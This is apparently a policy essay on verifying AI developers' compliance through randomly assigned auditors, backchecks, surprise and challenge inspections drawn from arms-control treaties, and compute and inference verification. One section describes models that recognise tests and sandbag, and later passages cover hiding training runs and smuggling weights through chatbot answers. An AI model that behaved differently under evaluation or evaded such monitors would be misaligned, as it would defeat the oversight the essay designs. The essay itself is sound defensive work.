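Suppose the pool has six firms, and one of them would go easy on the developer. A fair draw selects that firm one time in six. If the developer can reject one firm after the draw, it rejects the first firm drawn unless it is the friendly one, and the regulator draws again from the remaining five. The friendly firm now has a two in six chance of getting the job, because it can be drawn first or second. With k rejections, the chance is (k + 1)/6. If the developer must instead strike k firms off the list before the draw, it only shrinks the pool, and the chance is 1/(6 − k).

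| Firms the developer may reject | Chance of the friendly firm, rejecting before the draw | Chance of the friendly firm, rejecting after the draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 17% |
| 1 | 20% | 33% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |

Each time a developer rejects an auditor after the draw, it gets another draw, much as it could by withholding its number when the seed is drawn jointly. Developers should therefore declare conflicts of interest, with evidence, before the draw. The regulator should rule on them and publish the list of eligible audit firms, and the result of the draw should then be final. If a real conflict comes to light later, the regulator should first decide whether to remove the firm, and only then should anyone draw a replacement.

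A developer can also create conflicts of interest. If it hires the three strictest firms for small consulting jobs, they may all be disqualified for having a financial interest in it, and the friendly firm's chance of being chosen rises to 33%. To prevent this, firms in the pool should agree not to sell other services to any developer they might have to audit. The audit fee has to be high enough to make up for the lost work.

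Auditors can also skew the draw by turning down assignments. If strict firms tend to refuse a developer that treats them badly, the lenient ones are left to audit it. Before the draw, firms should declare how many audits they can carry out, and they should then accept the ones they are given.

Rotation limits how long an auditor and a developer have to grow close, but Gujarat's three-year limit didn't prevent false reports, since each plant still chose the next auditor. Rotation has also been hard to enact. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of mandatory rotation for American financial auditors, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 didn't include it.

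Frequent rotation is also expensive, because each new auditor has to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for complex clients. For AI, a three-year term with no immediate second term seems reasonable. The developer then can't reward the auditor by extending her contract. It also shouldn't be able to end the contract early without the regulator's consent.

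### Backchecking an AI audit

An AI audit might involve 50 separate checks, such as whether a log matches its hash or a filter was on at a given hour. A second team could repeat ten of them, chosen at random. If the first auditor misreported one check, the second team has a 20% chance of selecting it. If she misreported five, it has about a 69% chance of selecting at least one. These chances are high enough to worry an auditor who expects to be in the pool for years.

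Backchecks are in one way easier for AI records than for smoke, because a record that the developer has committed to can't change between visits. A single disagreement may therefore show that one of the two teams made a mistake or lied. Pollution can change, so the researchers in Gujarat had to look for a pattern across many readings. A live AI system can change too, but the second team can check the stored settings and logs from the hour of the first visit.

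Auditors should not backcheck competitors who may later backcheck them, because they could agree to overlook each other's mistakes. Gujarat avoided this by using engineering colleges, which backchecked plants in the experiment but never served as their auditors. AI regulators could use their own staff, a government institute or a university group with no contracts in the industry.

Backcheckers also need access. DLA Piper (2026) points out that the Illinois law gives no state body an explicit right to unredacted audit reports. The developer can also bar auditors from copying or removing material, so they may have no working papers for a second team to check. Unless the legislature changes this, the audit contract has to give backcheckers the same access as the first auditor. According to Jefferson Public Radio, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026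 that similarly urged developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff.

A bonus for accuracy would have to change to work with so few firms. The Gujarat scheme paid auditors according to their rank, but in a pool of four the lowest quarter is a single firm, which would lose money even if it made only one more mistake than the others. Paying for a fixed level of agreement with the backchecks would be fairer. The bonus should never depend on the number of violations an auditor finds, because that would reward false alarms.

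### Where the money could come from

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the present arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the developer Anthropic has also endorsed this idea.

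| Who pays or employs the auditor | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A voluntary pool | Developers could start one now | A developer can leave after a bad report |
| A compulsory levy | No developer can withdraw its share | Needs legislation |
| Insurers | They lose money if an audit misses a danger | Their losses stop at the policy's limit |
| The regulator, using its own staff | No need to win customers | Hard to hire and keep experts |
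| A public body that embeds evaluators at the developer | They see daily work | They may come to identify with colleagues on site |

Insurers have done this before. Malackowski and Malackowski recall that in 1894 an insurance investigator opened a laboratory in Chicago, later Underwriters Laboratories, to test electrical products, which were burning down buildings. Fires are common enough for insurers to learn from claims, but the Illinois law addresses rare disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An insurer with a policy limit of $200 million loses the same amount whether the damage is $200 million or $20 billion, so it has little reason to pay for checks against the worst cases.

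Using the regulator's own staff removes the commercial pressure but doesn't guarantee good inspections. Gujarat's court introduced private audits because it thought government inspections had failed.

Embedded evaluators probably need random assignment and outside pay more than visiting auditors do, because they spend longer with the people they check. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research arguing that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results suggest that better incentives can at least reduce the problem, but the auditors there spent only about three days a year at each plant.

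A levy on developers looks like the best main source of money. The regulator would draw the auditors and use its own staff or a university for backchecks. In Illinois, the agency will charge large developers a share of its administrative costs, but extending this charge to audits would require a change in the law. If each audit cost $1 million, the low end for the second assurance level that Brundage and colleagues describe, and backchecks added a fifth, each developer would pay $1.2 million a year. That is less than a quarter of one percent of the revenue at which the audit requirement applies.

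## Carrying out short-notice and challenge inspections

When the draw selects a visit, an auditor sets off for the developer's office or data centre. The developer can change what she will find from the moment anyone there learns she is coming until she has a copy of the records. Most of the rules for a visit either shorten that interval or require a record of what happens during it.

### How much notice to give

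Nuclear inspectors give different amounts of notice depending on what they are checking. According to IAEA (2022), they normally give a week's notice of a routine inspection, but only 24 hours if the plant handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%. The agency can carry out some routine inspections at random with no notice.

The sensitive rooms at centrifuge enrichment plants are the cascade halls, which hold the linked centrifuges. Boyer and colleagues describe the 1983 agreement that requires operators to let inspectors into these halls within two hours, even on an unannounced visit. The main purpose is to catch operators making highly enriched uranium. Two hours is probably too short to rearrange the equipment and remove every trace of that production, but it may be long enough to disconnect a cylinder of undeclared uranium, so the researchers wanted cameras to cover those two hours.

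The right notice period therefore depends on how quickly someone could hide the violation. For an AI developer, rough guesses might look like this:

| Time available | Records | Configurations | Running jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours | Delete a model or log that nobody else holds | Switch a filter back on, or send requests to a safer model | Stop a job and clear its chips |
| Two days | Edit a few uncommitted logs so that they agree | Rebuild the settings of a whole product | Move a job to rented chips elsewhere |
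| Two weeks | Write missing approvals, or rerun skipped tests and backdate them | Retrain a small model to refuse what it used to allow | Finish the job and prepare a harmless explanation |

An auditor could improve on these guesses by asking a cooperative developer's engineers to try each change and time how long it takes. Some changes would be very fast. For example, a 10-gigabit connection can move a two-terabyte model to another site in under half an hour.

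Short notice helps most with violations that take hours or days to hide, such as an unapproved training run spread over thousands of chips. No practical notice period is short enough to catch a developer who can switch a filter back on in a minute, so the auditor has to check for that using committed records, as in the mailbox system. For governance documents that the developer has already committed to, a week's notice does little harm and makes the right people more likely to be in the office.

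The notice period should be measured up to the moment the auditor gets access, because an hour's notice followed by four hours of security training gives the developer five hours to prepare.

### Freezing the records

Boyer and colleagues suggest that the IAEA could switch on its cameras when it announces an inspection, or leave them running all the time. Cameras that start with the announcement record less of the plant's ordinary business. But they miss anything the operator did before the announcement, which matters if someone leaked the date.

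An AI developer could do much the same with software. When the auditor sends a signed notice, the logging system closes the current batch of records, publishes its hash and suspends all deletions. It also starts copying every settings change to storage that the auditor controls. These steps should happen automatically, because staff could delay them if they had to be done by hand.

A request to leave evidence in place works only if the host is willing to comply. In 2025, the OPCW postponed a visit to a Syrian military base because it could not be sure its inspectors would be safe. It advised the Syrian authorities to keep the undeclared items there secure and in their original location, since some might count as chemical weapons. Inspectors did not arrive until 27 January 2026, which would have given an authority that wanted to hide the items plenty of time to move them.

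The freeze should cover all the developer's sites, even if the auditor visits only one. The IAEA sometimes inspects two plants at almost the same time, because their operators could otherwise lend each other nuclear material, which inspectors would then count twice. A developer could similarly move a secret job to a second data centre while the auditor is at the first.

Work can continue during the freeze. If a training run uses 50,000 chips at $2 an hour each, stopping it costs $100,000 an hour, while saving a copy of the model costs very little. Engineers may also need to change a filter because someone is attacking the product. They should be able to, provided the system keeps the old settings and logs the change.

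### Access and the protection of secrets

Inspectors and hosts rarely trust each other's equipment. According to Baker, the usual compromise in nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia is that the host escorts the inspectors, supplies some of their equipment and checks the rest, and the inspectors can test the equipment against known standards.

An AI developer will probably want the auditor to use company computers near valuable model weights. She can test them by hashing a file whose hash she already knows. She can also send the developer's public chatbot an unusual question on the morning of the inspection and ask to see it in the log when she arrives, since a missing question would show that the log is incomplete.

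*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reproduces the convention's detailed rules on shielding secrets. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed substances are present. It must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered is unrelated to the suspicion, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

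The Chemical Weapons Convention lets an inspected site log off its computers and limit chemical analysis to checking for listed chemicals. The limit on analysis is a better model for AI audits, because logging off the computers would make most of them impossible. The auditor could run an agreed program on the developer's machine that reports only whether a filter was on at 14:00, or whether the stored weights match their published hash. The auditor would never see the weights.

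But the auditor would still need a reason to trust the machine. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, consider this problem between rival states, where the transparency that proves compliance may also make a state less secure. They propose running checks on confidential data in a data centre that both sides have verified. They judge that states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after about five years of serious effort. An auditor working under one country's laws has an easier task, because she can question staff under oath if the legislature allows it, and a court can order the seizure of a suspicious machine.

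According to Baker, the START I treaty banned the concealment of missile-test data but allowed 11 exceptions a year. Letting an AI developer withhold even one item without explanation would seriously weaken an audit that relies on sampling. If a developer with 50 false logs among 1,000 can withhold one log from a sample of 20, the auditor's chance of catching the developer drops from 65% to about 26%, because the sample then has to contain at least two false logs. Anything too sensitive for the first auditor should therefore go to another auditor whom the developer has already cleared.

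The Convention also lets a host ask inspectors to enter only a set number of buildings, which the inspectors choose. If evidence lies in one of 20 buildings and they may enter five at random, they have a 25% chance of finding it. That may be enough for one of many routine visits, but an inspector following up a specific suspicion should be able to go straight to the building concerned.

### Models that recognise a test

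During the visit, the auditor may want to test a model as well as read its records. Surprise helps less with testing, because staff need warning to prepare, but a model can often recognize a test from the questions themselves. Since 2025, developers and outside testers have reported models writing during an evaluation that they suspect they are being tested. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability when someone evaluates it, among the open-ended challenges in testing models.

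Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of ordinary conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the auditor's tests, the auditor will measure a failure rate of 2%. Running ten times as many tests will make that estimate more precise but won't bring it closer to 10%.

An inspector can reduce the risk that her visit influences the model's answers by sampling records of real use, because the model gave those answers before the audit began. To check a newer model, she can give it stored requests from real users, though this is less realistic if the model has to use tools or websites that have since changed.

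An auditor who reads users' conversations with the model can still miss rare violations. If the model breaks a rule once in 10,000 conversations, she needs about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it. Users may not yet have made the request that worries her most. They also didn't agree to have a stranger read their conversations. Software can remove names and pass on only the suspicious conversations, but she then has to check a random sample of the rest. She still needs tests for rare dangers, preferably built from real requests and kept secret from the developer.

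### Disputes and the report

The auditor and the developer may disagree about whether a system falls within the audit. If the developer keeps the only copy of the disputed records while the two sides argue, it benefits from delay. The developer should therefore hand over the records the same day, encrypted so that only an independent arbitrator can open them. The arbitrator can then take a day or two to decide without disadvantaging the auditor.

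Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors send a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base, and the final report must assess how much access and cooperation they received. An AI auditor should do the same and record the times of the notice, her arrival, the first record she opened and every refusal, because a finding of no violation is worth much less if she waited six hours to be let in.

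### Challenge inspections of chemical weapons

A challenge inspection is an inspection that a party demands outside the random schedule because of a specific suspicion. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the best-developed rules for these inspections. It had 193 member states in December 2025, according to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm.

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* explains that any member of the convention may request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, whether or not that country has declared it. The request must identify the suspected breach and the information behind it. The host must allow the inspection.

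The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop a challenge inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. This requires a three-quarter majority of all its members, and neither of the two countries concerned may take part in the decision. FDD (2024), a memo from an American think tank, gives the council's size as 41, so the majority is 31 votes. An inspection therefore goes ahead if 11 members abstain, whereas 11 abstentions would block it if the council had to approve each inspection by the same majority.

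Even with the minimum notice, a host can have five days between learning the location of a challenge inspection and having to let the inspectors in. It learns the location at least 12 hours before they reach the country, and has up to 108 hours after they arrive there to give them access. In that time it can dispute the boundary of the site, first where they enter the country and then at the site itself.

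The host has up to 12 hours after the inspectors arrive to start recording which vehicles leave the site, so departures may go unrecorded for the first 24 hours after the notice. Inspectors can search some departing vehicles, but not people or their private cars. These rules may be adequate for stopping the removal of tonnes of chemicals, but an AI developer's employee could walk out with a model on a drive in her pocket.

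No country had requested a challenge inspection by 2021, and there is no public sign that any has since. By contrast, UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, counts 3,518 chemical weapons inspections by the end of August 2025. The OPCW's members still instruct it to stay ready for a challenge inspection.

States have had opportunities to request a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one of Syria instead of launching air strikes in April 2018. In November 2026, Britain accused Russia of using riot-control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain called for the OPCW to identify those responsible,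 which is a different procedure from a challenge inspection.

A likely reason for the reluctance is that requesting an inspection means publicly accusing another government. The accuser may have to reveal how it got its information, and if the host uses the five days to clean up, the inspectors will find nothing and the accuser will look foolish. The lack of past requests probably makes this worse, because the first one would be a diplomatic event in itself. Masterson (2021) urged members to establish a precedent. The threat of a challenge may have deterred some violations, but it must be a weak threat after almost 30 years without a request.

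### Who could challenge an AI developer

An AI scheme could give a limited number of challenges to the auditor, the regulator or rival developers.

| Who holds the challenges | Main advantage | Main danger | Possible yearly limit for each developer inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Often the first to see that records disagree | May stay quiet to please a client | Two, with no need for anyone's approval |
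| Regulator | Can act on reports from staff | May time visits to disrupt a launch | Four, with sealed reasons filed beforehand |
| Rival developers | Can tell when a product seems to need more computing power than its maker declared | Spying, harassment and retaliation | One each, made through the regulator |

Rival developers are the most awkward challengers. If each of six developers could challenge every other once a year, a single company could face five inspections a year. At the Convention's limit of 84 hours per inspection, that is more than 17 days. A company that is challenged may also retaliate with a challenge of its own. In such a small industry, though, the companies are perhaps more likely to agree quietly never to challenge one another.

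The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the accusing country send an observer if the host agrees, but keeps both countries' nationals off the inspection team. An AI scheme should not let the accusing company send an observer, because the observer would be visiting a competitor's laboratory. It should also exclude inspectors who recently worked for either company.

Making the challenger pay whenever inspectors find nothing would prevent some abuse, but it would also discourage honest challenges. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance of a violation and a visit costs $500,000. The rival would expect to pay $350,000, while most of the benefit of finding a violation would go to the public. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a more sensible rule, under which its council considers charging the accuser only if the accuser abused the right to request an inspection.

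The regulator should probably hold most of the challenges. The IAEA has a similar power. If it considers a country's explanations inadequate, it can seek a special inspection after consulting that country. The auditor should also have a couple of challenges in case the regulator is slow or under political pressure. Rival developers could submit evidence to the regulator instead of holding challenges of their own, which would lose little and avoid most of the retaliation.

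### Using random visits as cover

A random visit doesn't imply that the developer is suspected of wrongdoing. If a developer receives an average of 12 random visits a year and two prompted by suspicion, a given visit has only a one in seven chance of being a challenge inspection. This protects an innocent developer from damaging headlines. It also protects an engineer who reported a problem, because her managers can't conclude from the auditor's arrival that someone made a report.

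Random visits can hide which inspections are challenges only if the notice doesn't reveal the reason for the visit. Under its additional agreements with many countries, the IAEA can visit some places selectively to check that nothing is undeclared, and others to resolve a question, but it must state its reasons in the written notice. An AI auditor should send notices that look the same for every visit and keep the reason for any challenge sealed until later.

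Proving that the schedule was random can also help identify whistleblowers who prompt challenge inspections. If the auditor publishes each day's proof the next day, as with a verifiable random function, everyone can immediately see which visits weren't randomly selected. She could instead publish the proofs every three months and say how many visits were challenges. Outsiders would wait longer to check her work, but a whistleblower would be much harder to identify.

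The auditor can sometimes look into a suspicion at the next random visit instead of issuing a challenge. If the chance of a visit is 3.3% each day, the average wait is about 30 days. That is acceptable for committed records, which will still be there, but too long if a dangerous model is running unmonitored. The auditor can also use a challenge to inspect a data centre that the developer never declared.

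### Refusal and delay

A developer with something to hide will pay a small fine to keep inspectors out, just as it would forfeit a small deposit to spoil the random audit draw. The penalty for refusing entry must therefore be at least as severe as the penalty for the worst violation the refusal might hide.

It should also follow automatically, because a regulator that has to decide each time will face lawyers, excuses and perhaps a call from a politician. A contract or statute could set out these steps:

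- At the deadline for entry, the auditor's signed timestamp goes to the regulator and the freeze stays in force.
- After two hours, the visit counts as a failed check, and the auditor can open every record from that day instead of a sample.
- After 24 hours, the developer must stop using the models concerned, inside the company as well as in public, until the auditor has finished.

Stopping a model that customers rely on could do real damage, so the developer needs a quick appeal to an on-call arbitrator. The steps should continue during the appeal unless the arbitrator orders otherwise.

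Some delays are genuine, such as when a building is on fire or a power cut has locked the doors. But if developers could postpone one visit a year without penalty, a dishonest developer would save the postponement for when it had a violation to hide. In the earlier example of a violation lasting 19 days, 13 random visits had a 51% chance of catching it. If the developer can put off one visit until the violation is over, inspectors catch it only when at least two visits fall within those 19 days, and the chance drops to about 15%. A postponement should therefore last only until the emergency ends, with the records still frozen and the auditor waiting outside.

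## Random checks on computing hardware and logs

Suppose a developer promises not to train on a certain dataset, uses it anyway for a fifth of a training run, and records harmless data in the log. It commits to the log within minutes. When the auditor opens the log months later, the hash matches even though the log was false from the start, because nobody has changed it since the commitment.

An auditor can check a developer's training records by repeating some of the computation. The developer commits to its training data, settings and checkpoints, and a random draw then picks a few of the segments between checkpoints. For each segment, a machine the auditor trusts loads the first checkpoint, trains it on the recorded data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the recorded data is wrong, the weights won't match.

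If the run has 100 segments and 20 are false, checking five at random has a 68% chance of finding at least one false segment and requires repeating 5% of the computation. Shorter segments make checking more efficient. With 1,000 segments, of which 200 are false, checking ten has an 89% chance and requires repeating only 1% of the run. But the developer then has to store ten times as many checkpoints, which take up about two petabytes for a two-terabyte model. Repeating 1% of a $100 million training run also costs about $1 million, as much as Brundage and colleagues' low estimate for a whole audit at the second assurance level.

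### Sampling chips

An auditor can only repeat runs that the developer has recorded. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed finding unrecorded runs by starting from the chips:

1. At random moments, built-in software freezes each AI chip, copies the part of a model's weights that is in its memory, and stores a hash of the copy. The moments have to be random because the developer could otherwise swap in different weights just beforehand.
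2. Inspectors draw chips at random from a register of who owns them. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
3. For each hash, the developer supplies the training record that it says produced those weights.
4. A small cluster that both sides trust, with no connection to outside networks, repeats parts of that training. If the results are close enough to the recorded ones, the inspectors accept the record and check whether the rules allowed the training it describes.

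The number of chips to draw depends on how many the forbidden run used. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips and spreads about 1.3 × 10^26 operations of forbidden training over a year. That takes about 4,000 chips, or 4% of the total. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will have saved at least one in the past month. A randomly drawn chip therefore has about a 3.8% chance of holding evidence, and for a chance p of finding some, inspectors need

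n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − 0.038)

For a 90% chance of catching a violation, inspectors need to sample about 60 chips a year, or five a month. Using fewer chips for longer barely helps the developer, because inspectors then have more months in which to select each chip. A run is legal until it passes the size limit, so earlier snapshots can't show a violation. The calculation therefore covers runs that go on to twice the limit.

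Smaller runs are much harder to find. A run the size of the one that produced GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would need only about ten of these chips for a year, so inspectors would have to examine about 24,300 of the 100,000.

Developers could also pool their chips. If ten developers with 100,000 chips each contribute 400 to a shared run, an auditor who checks 60 chips at one of them has only about a 21% chance of finding evidence. If auditors check 60 at each of the ten, the chance returns to 90%. Shavit suggests treating all chip owners as one large owner, but expects this to be practical only for the largest runs.

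The weakest part of the proposal is the fourth step, because a developer might invent a training record that leads to the right weights. Shavit builds on proof of learning, a method in which a developer shows that it trained a model by letting someone else repeat parts of the training. Other researchers have since found ways to fool that method. Shavit proposes some obstacles, such as requiring developers to generate a model's starting weights from a short seed, so that they can't disguise one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. But a provably secure method was still an open problem in 2023, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this kind of check as needing research and development. The proposal also depends on security features that many older chips lack, and it has no simple way to tell a chip training a model from one simulating the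 climate.

### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Later designs depend less on the chips themselves. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks for agreements between states:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that copy the data passing between chips
- sensors such as power meters, combined with recomputation
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

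Each layer, if fully implemented, should detect violations on its own, so a cheater would have to get past all of them. The researchers think states could start the last three with little preparation, but they expect that cheaters will be able to circumvent the first three until research advances substantially.

Harack and colleagues propose a shared data centre that would do the same job as Shavit's trusted cluster, but for a much wider range of rules. Simple verification devices in ordinary data centres would collect records of what the chips did, and the shared data centre would analyse them.

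The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system meant to avoid relying on any chip that both sides have to trust. Devices on the network cables hash all traffic in and out of the AI servers and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the developer keeps the traffic. Later, the verifier picks a random subset of the hashes, and the developer feeds the matching traffic into a sealed facility on its own site. Several machines from different suppliers repeat the computation there and compare results, and only an agreed summary leaves the facility.

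A hash doesn't show where one file ends and the next begins. The developer therefore supplies an index, which might identify the traffic between two times as the answer to a certain request. The verifier can check this against the traffic, so nobody has to trust the index.

This design, the most ambitious of the three, is meant to detect even an approved model doing forbidden work, such as running a covert influence campaign. It should also work with existing AI hardware and, in principle, off-the-shelf parts. But it is still a design open to criticism, and a similar proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), offers only a schematic of the device on the cables.

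In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested power meters on real chips and calculated how much hidden computation a power reading could leave undetected. On NVIDIA A100 chips, the worst case was 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity, so the reading sets no useful limit. If the verifier can also repeat the declared work under known conditions, the figure can fall to 0.059 times declared capacity. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, that would still allow hidden work equal to that of 590 chips.

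Power readings seem better at showing what kind of work the chips are doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that a meter can detect training disguised as answering users' requests. After a day, the best disguise escaped detection in about one run in seven, but it needed 93% more computing power to train the model equally well. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites a collection of electrical recordings from newer NVIDIA H200 chips, including some with hidden training. Other researchers could use the collection to test such methods.

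| Design | What it could detect | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Large forbidden training runs on registered chips | A design with an unsolved problem at its centre |
| Baker and colleagues | False declarations, and undeclared work at known or hidden sites | Methods that rely on people are ready to use; the technical ones need more research |
| Harack and colleagues | Broken rules on training or using models in data centres | A proposal |
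| *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* | Hidden training, unapproved models and forbidden uses of approved ones | A working draft |
| Power meters | Training disguised as other work | Tests on real chips |

### Why a rerun rarely gives the same answer

Even an honest developer's results may not match a rerun exactly, because computers round numbers as they add them, and adding them in a different order can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant figures and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then adds the other 4 and rounds down to 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

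An AI chip adds thousands of numbers at once, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests it is handling together. The order affects the result, though usually only slightly. But a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one it picks, and with it the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model was given the same input 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and produced 80 different answers.

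In training, each step starts from the previous result, so the differences build up. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found that longer segments produced larger errors. But shorter segments require the developer to compute hashes more often, which slows training. When the researchers checked models' answers instead of their training, errors in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, were too large for a meaningful guarantee, because an auditor who accepted them would also accept some deliberate changes.

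### How much difference to allow

An auditor therefore needs a tolerance that allows for honest rounding but not for cheating. Karvonen and colleagues set one for language models' answers by controlling the randomness in how a model picks each token. The model scores every possible token, and the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. If the developer and the auditor generate the noise from the same seed, the auditor's copy of the model should nearly always pick the same token. In the researchers' tests, it did so more than 98% of the time.

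When the tokens differ, the auditor measures the gap between their totals. Suppose her copy of the model gives "cat" a total of 8.31 and "dog" 8.29, and the developer's answer has "dog". The gap of 0.02 is probably due to rounding. If the answer has "fish", with a total of 3.10, the gap is 5.21 and something is probably wrong. She averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from honest runs on several kinds of chips. She can feed the whole text through the model at once, which is often three to five times as fast as generating the answer again.

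Karvonen and colleagues tested the method at a false-alarm rate of 1%, meaning it wrongly flags one honest batch in 100. Within 300 tokens, it almost perfectly separated a model from a copy with its weights compressed to four bits each. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens for a subtler change, which was storing the model's working memory at lower precision. With the largest model and a mixture of chips, the basic method missed two very small changes. One made token choice slightly more random, and the other picked randomly between two leading tokens 1% of the time. The method caught both when the auditor used the same chips and software as the developer.

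Averaging works best for detecting changes that affect every answer. If a developer sends one request in 100 to a different model, the auditor has to sample about 300 requests for a 95% chance of including at least one that went to that model.

A 1% false-alarm rate is also too high for one flagged batch to prove a violation. An auditor who checks 50 batches from an honest developer has a 39% chance of flagging at least one. After a flag, she should test more tokens or match the developer's hardware more closely, and accuse the developer only if the mismatch persists. The working draft on low-trust verification recommends testing the system beforehand to learn what causes false alarms, and agreeing on steps for investigating a mismatch.

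In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) use much the same method to detect someone smuggling a model's weights out of a company by hiding them in its chatbot's answers. On a model with 30 billion parameters, they report limiting the hidden information to less than 0.5%, which would slow the theft at least 200-fold. They give a false-alarm rate of below 1% in the abstract but 0.01% in their list of contributions. Over a million honest checks, the first rate would mean up to 10,000 false alarms and the second 100.

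The developer could instead supply a mathematical proof that it ran the right model. The proof can keep the model hidden from the auditor, but producing it is very slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took about 44 minutes per token for a fairly small model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) reduces the computation by requiring proofs only for the auditor's own requests. The auditor sends these like any other user and demands proof only after the answers arrive, so the provider can't treat them differently. The provider proves how far its answers are from what the claimed model would produce, and the auditor looks for a pattern in these differences over many requests.

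Some systems save more work by checking only part of each answer's computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that choosing which requests to sample is separate from choosing which parts of each request to sample. Suppose a developer tampers with 10% of requests, each time in one of the model's 80 layers. An auditor who draws 100 requests and checks every layer is almost certain to find the tampering. If she draws only eight layers from each request, her chance falls to 63%.

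### Recording enough for an exact match

Auditors may have less need to tolerate small numerical differences than most researchers have assumed. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that a rerun matches the original to the last digit if the auditor knows the type of chip, the software versions, the number format, how the work was split between chips and how many requests the chip handled together. Most of these rarely change. The number of requests does change, but recording it takes only one extra number each time the model runs.

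The exceptions were some compressed models whose software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. Switching to other software for the same model fixed this. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor, so the auditor may not need the same chips as the developer.

Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical tests to remain necessary because companies use many kinds of chips and software. They are probably right for a customer comparing several cloud providers. An auditor with a contract, however, can require the developer to record the details Cankaya lists, and then any mismatch needs an explanation. Cankaya's experiments cover only running a model, not training one, so rerunning segments of a training run will probably still require some tolerance for mismatches.

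### Who picks the segments

Even a precise comparison is no use if the developer can influence which segments the auditor repeats. Cloud storage researchers have studied a similar problem, in which a customer wants to check that a provider still has all of a large file without downloading it. *Keyword-Based Delegable Proofs of Storage* (2017) describes the usual solution. The customer attaches a tag to each block of the file and later selects blocks at random, and the provider has to compute an answer from those blocks and their tags.

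In a proof of retrievability, the customer adds redundancy to a file before storing it, so the file survives the loss of some blocks. If any 90% of the blocks are enough to rebuild it, the provider can destroy the file only by losing more than 10% of them, and checking 50 random blocks will detect a loss that large more than 99% of the time. AI records have no such redundancy, so a single false segment can matter, and a small random sample will usually miss it.

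Customers may not want to run these checks themselves. *Outsourced Proofs of Retrievability* (Armknecht and colleagues, 2014) describes a scheme that lets an outside auditor run them, and the researchers built a working prototype. The auditor might collude with the provider and ask only for blocks that the provider still has, so the scheme uses a public source of randomness to choose the blocks. An AI audit can do the same with a randomness beacon.

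*Reverse Fingerprinting* (2019) considers what happens if one of the parties makes the selection instead. An auditor colluding with the customer could ask for one selection and later claim to have asked for another, which would make an honest provider look guilty. A customer colluding with the provider could make the same selection every time, so the provider would need to keep only one answer. The paper also criticises public randomness, because the auditor can read it, work out the expected answers and pass them to the provider. It suggests having the customer contribute a secret.

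An AI audit can do the same by adding the regulator's secret number to the beacon value and giving the developer a short deadline to open the selected records. *Cumulus* (2019) describes another storage scheme and claims it is secure unless the customer, auditor and provider all collude. In an AI audit, the beacon's operators would also have to collude.

### Hidden sites and shared chips

A fair random draw won't catch forbidden work that a data-centre operator has moved to a site that isn't on the list. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread large training runs over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so auditors can't safely ignore small sites.

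Recomputation can catch some training done at unlisted sites. Suppose a developer trains a model at such a site for two weeks and then loads the improved weights into its declared cluster. The recorded training can't explain the change in weights from one checkpoint to the next, so a rerun of that segment will fail if the random draw selects it. The auditor can improve the odds by comparing all neighbouring checkpoints and always rerunning segments with unusually large changes. But if the model never returns to the declared cluster, the cluster's records will contain no trace of the unlisted training, and the auditor has to rely on evidence from chip deliveries, electricity use and staff.

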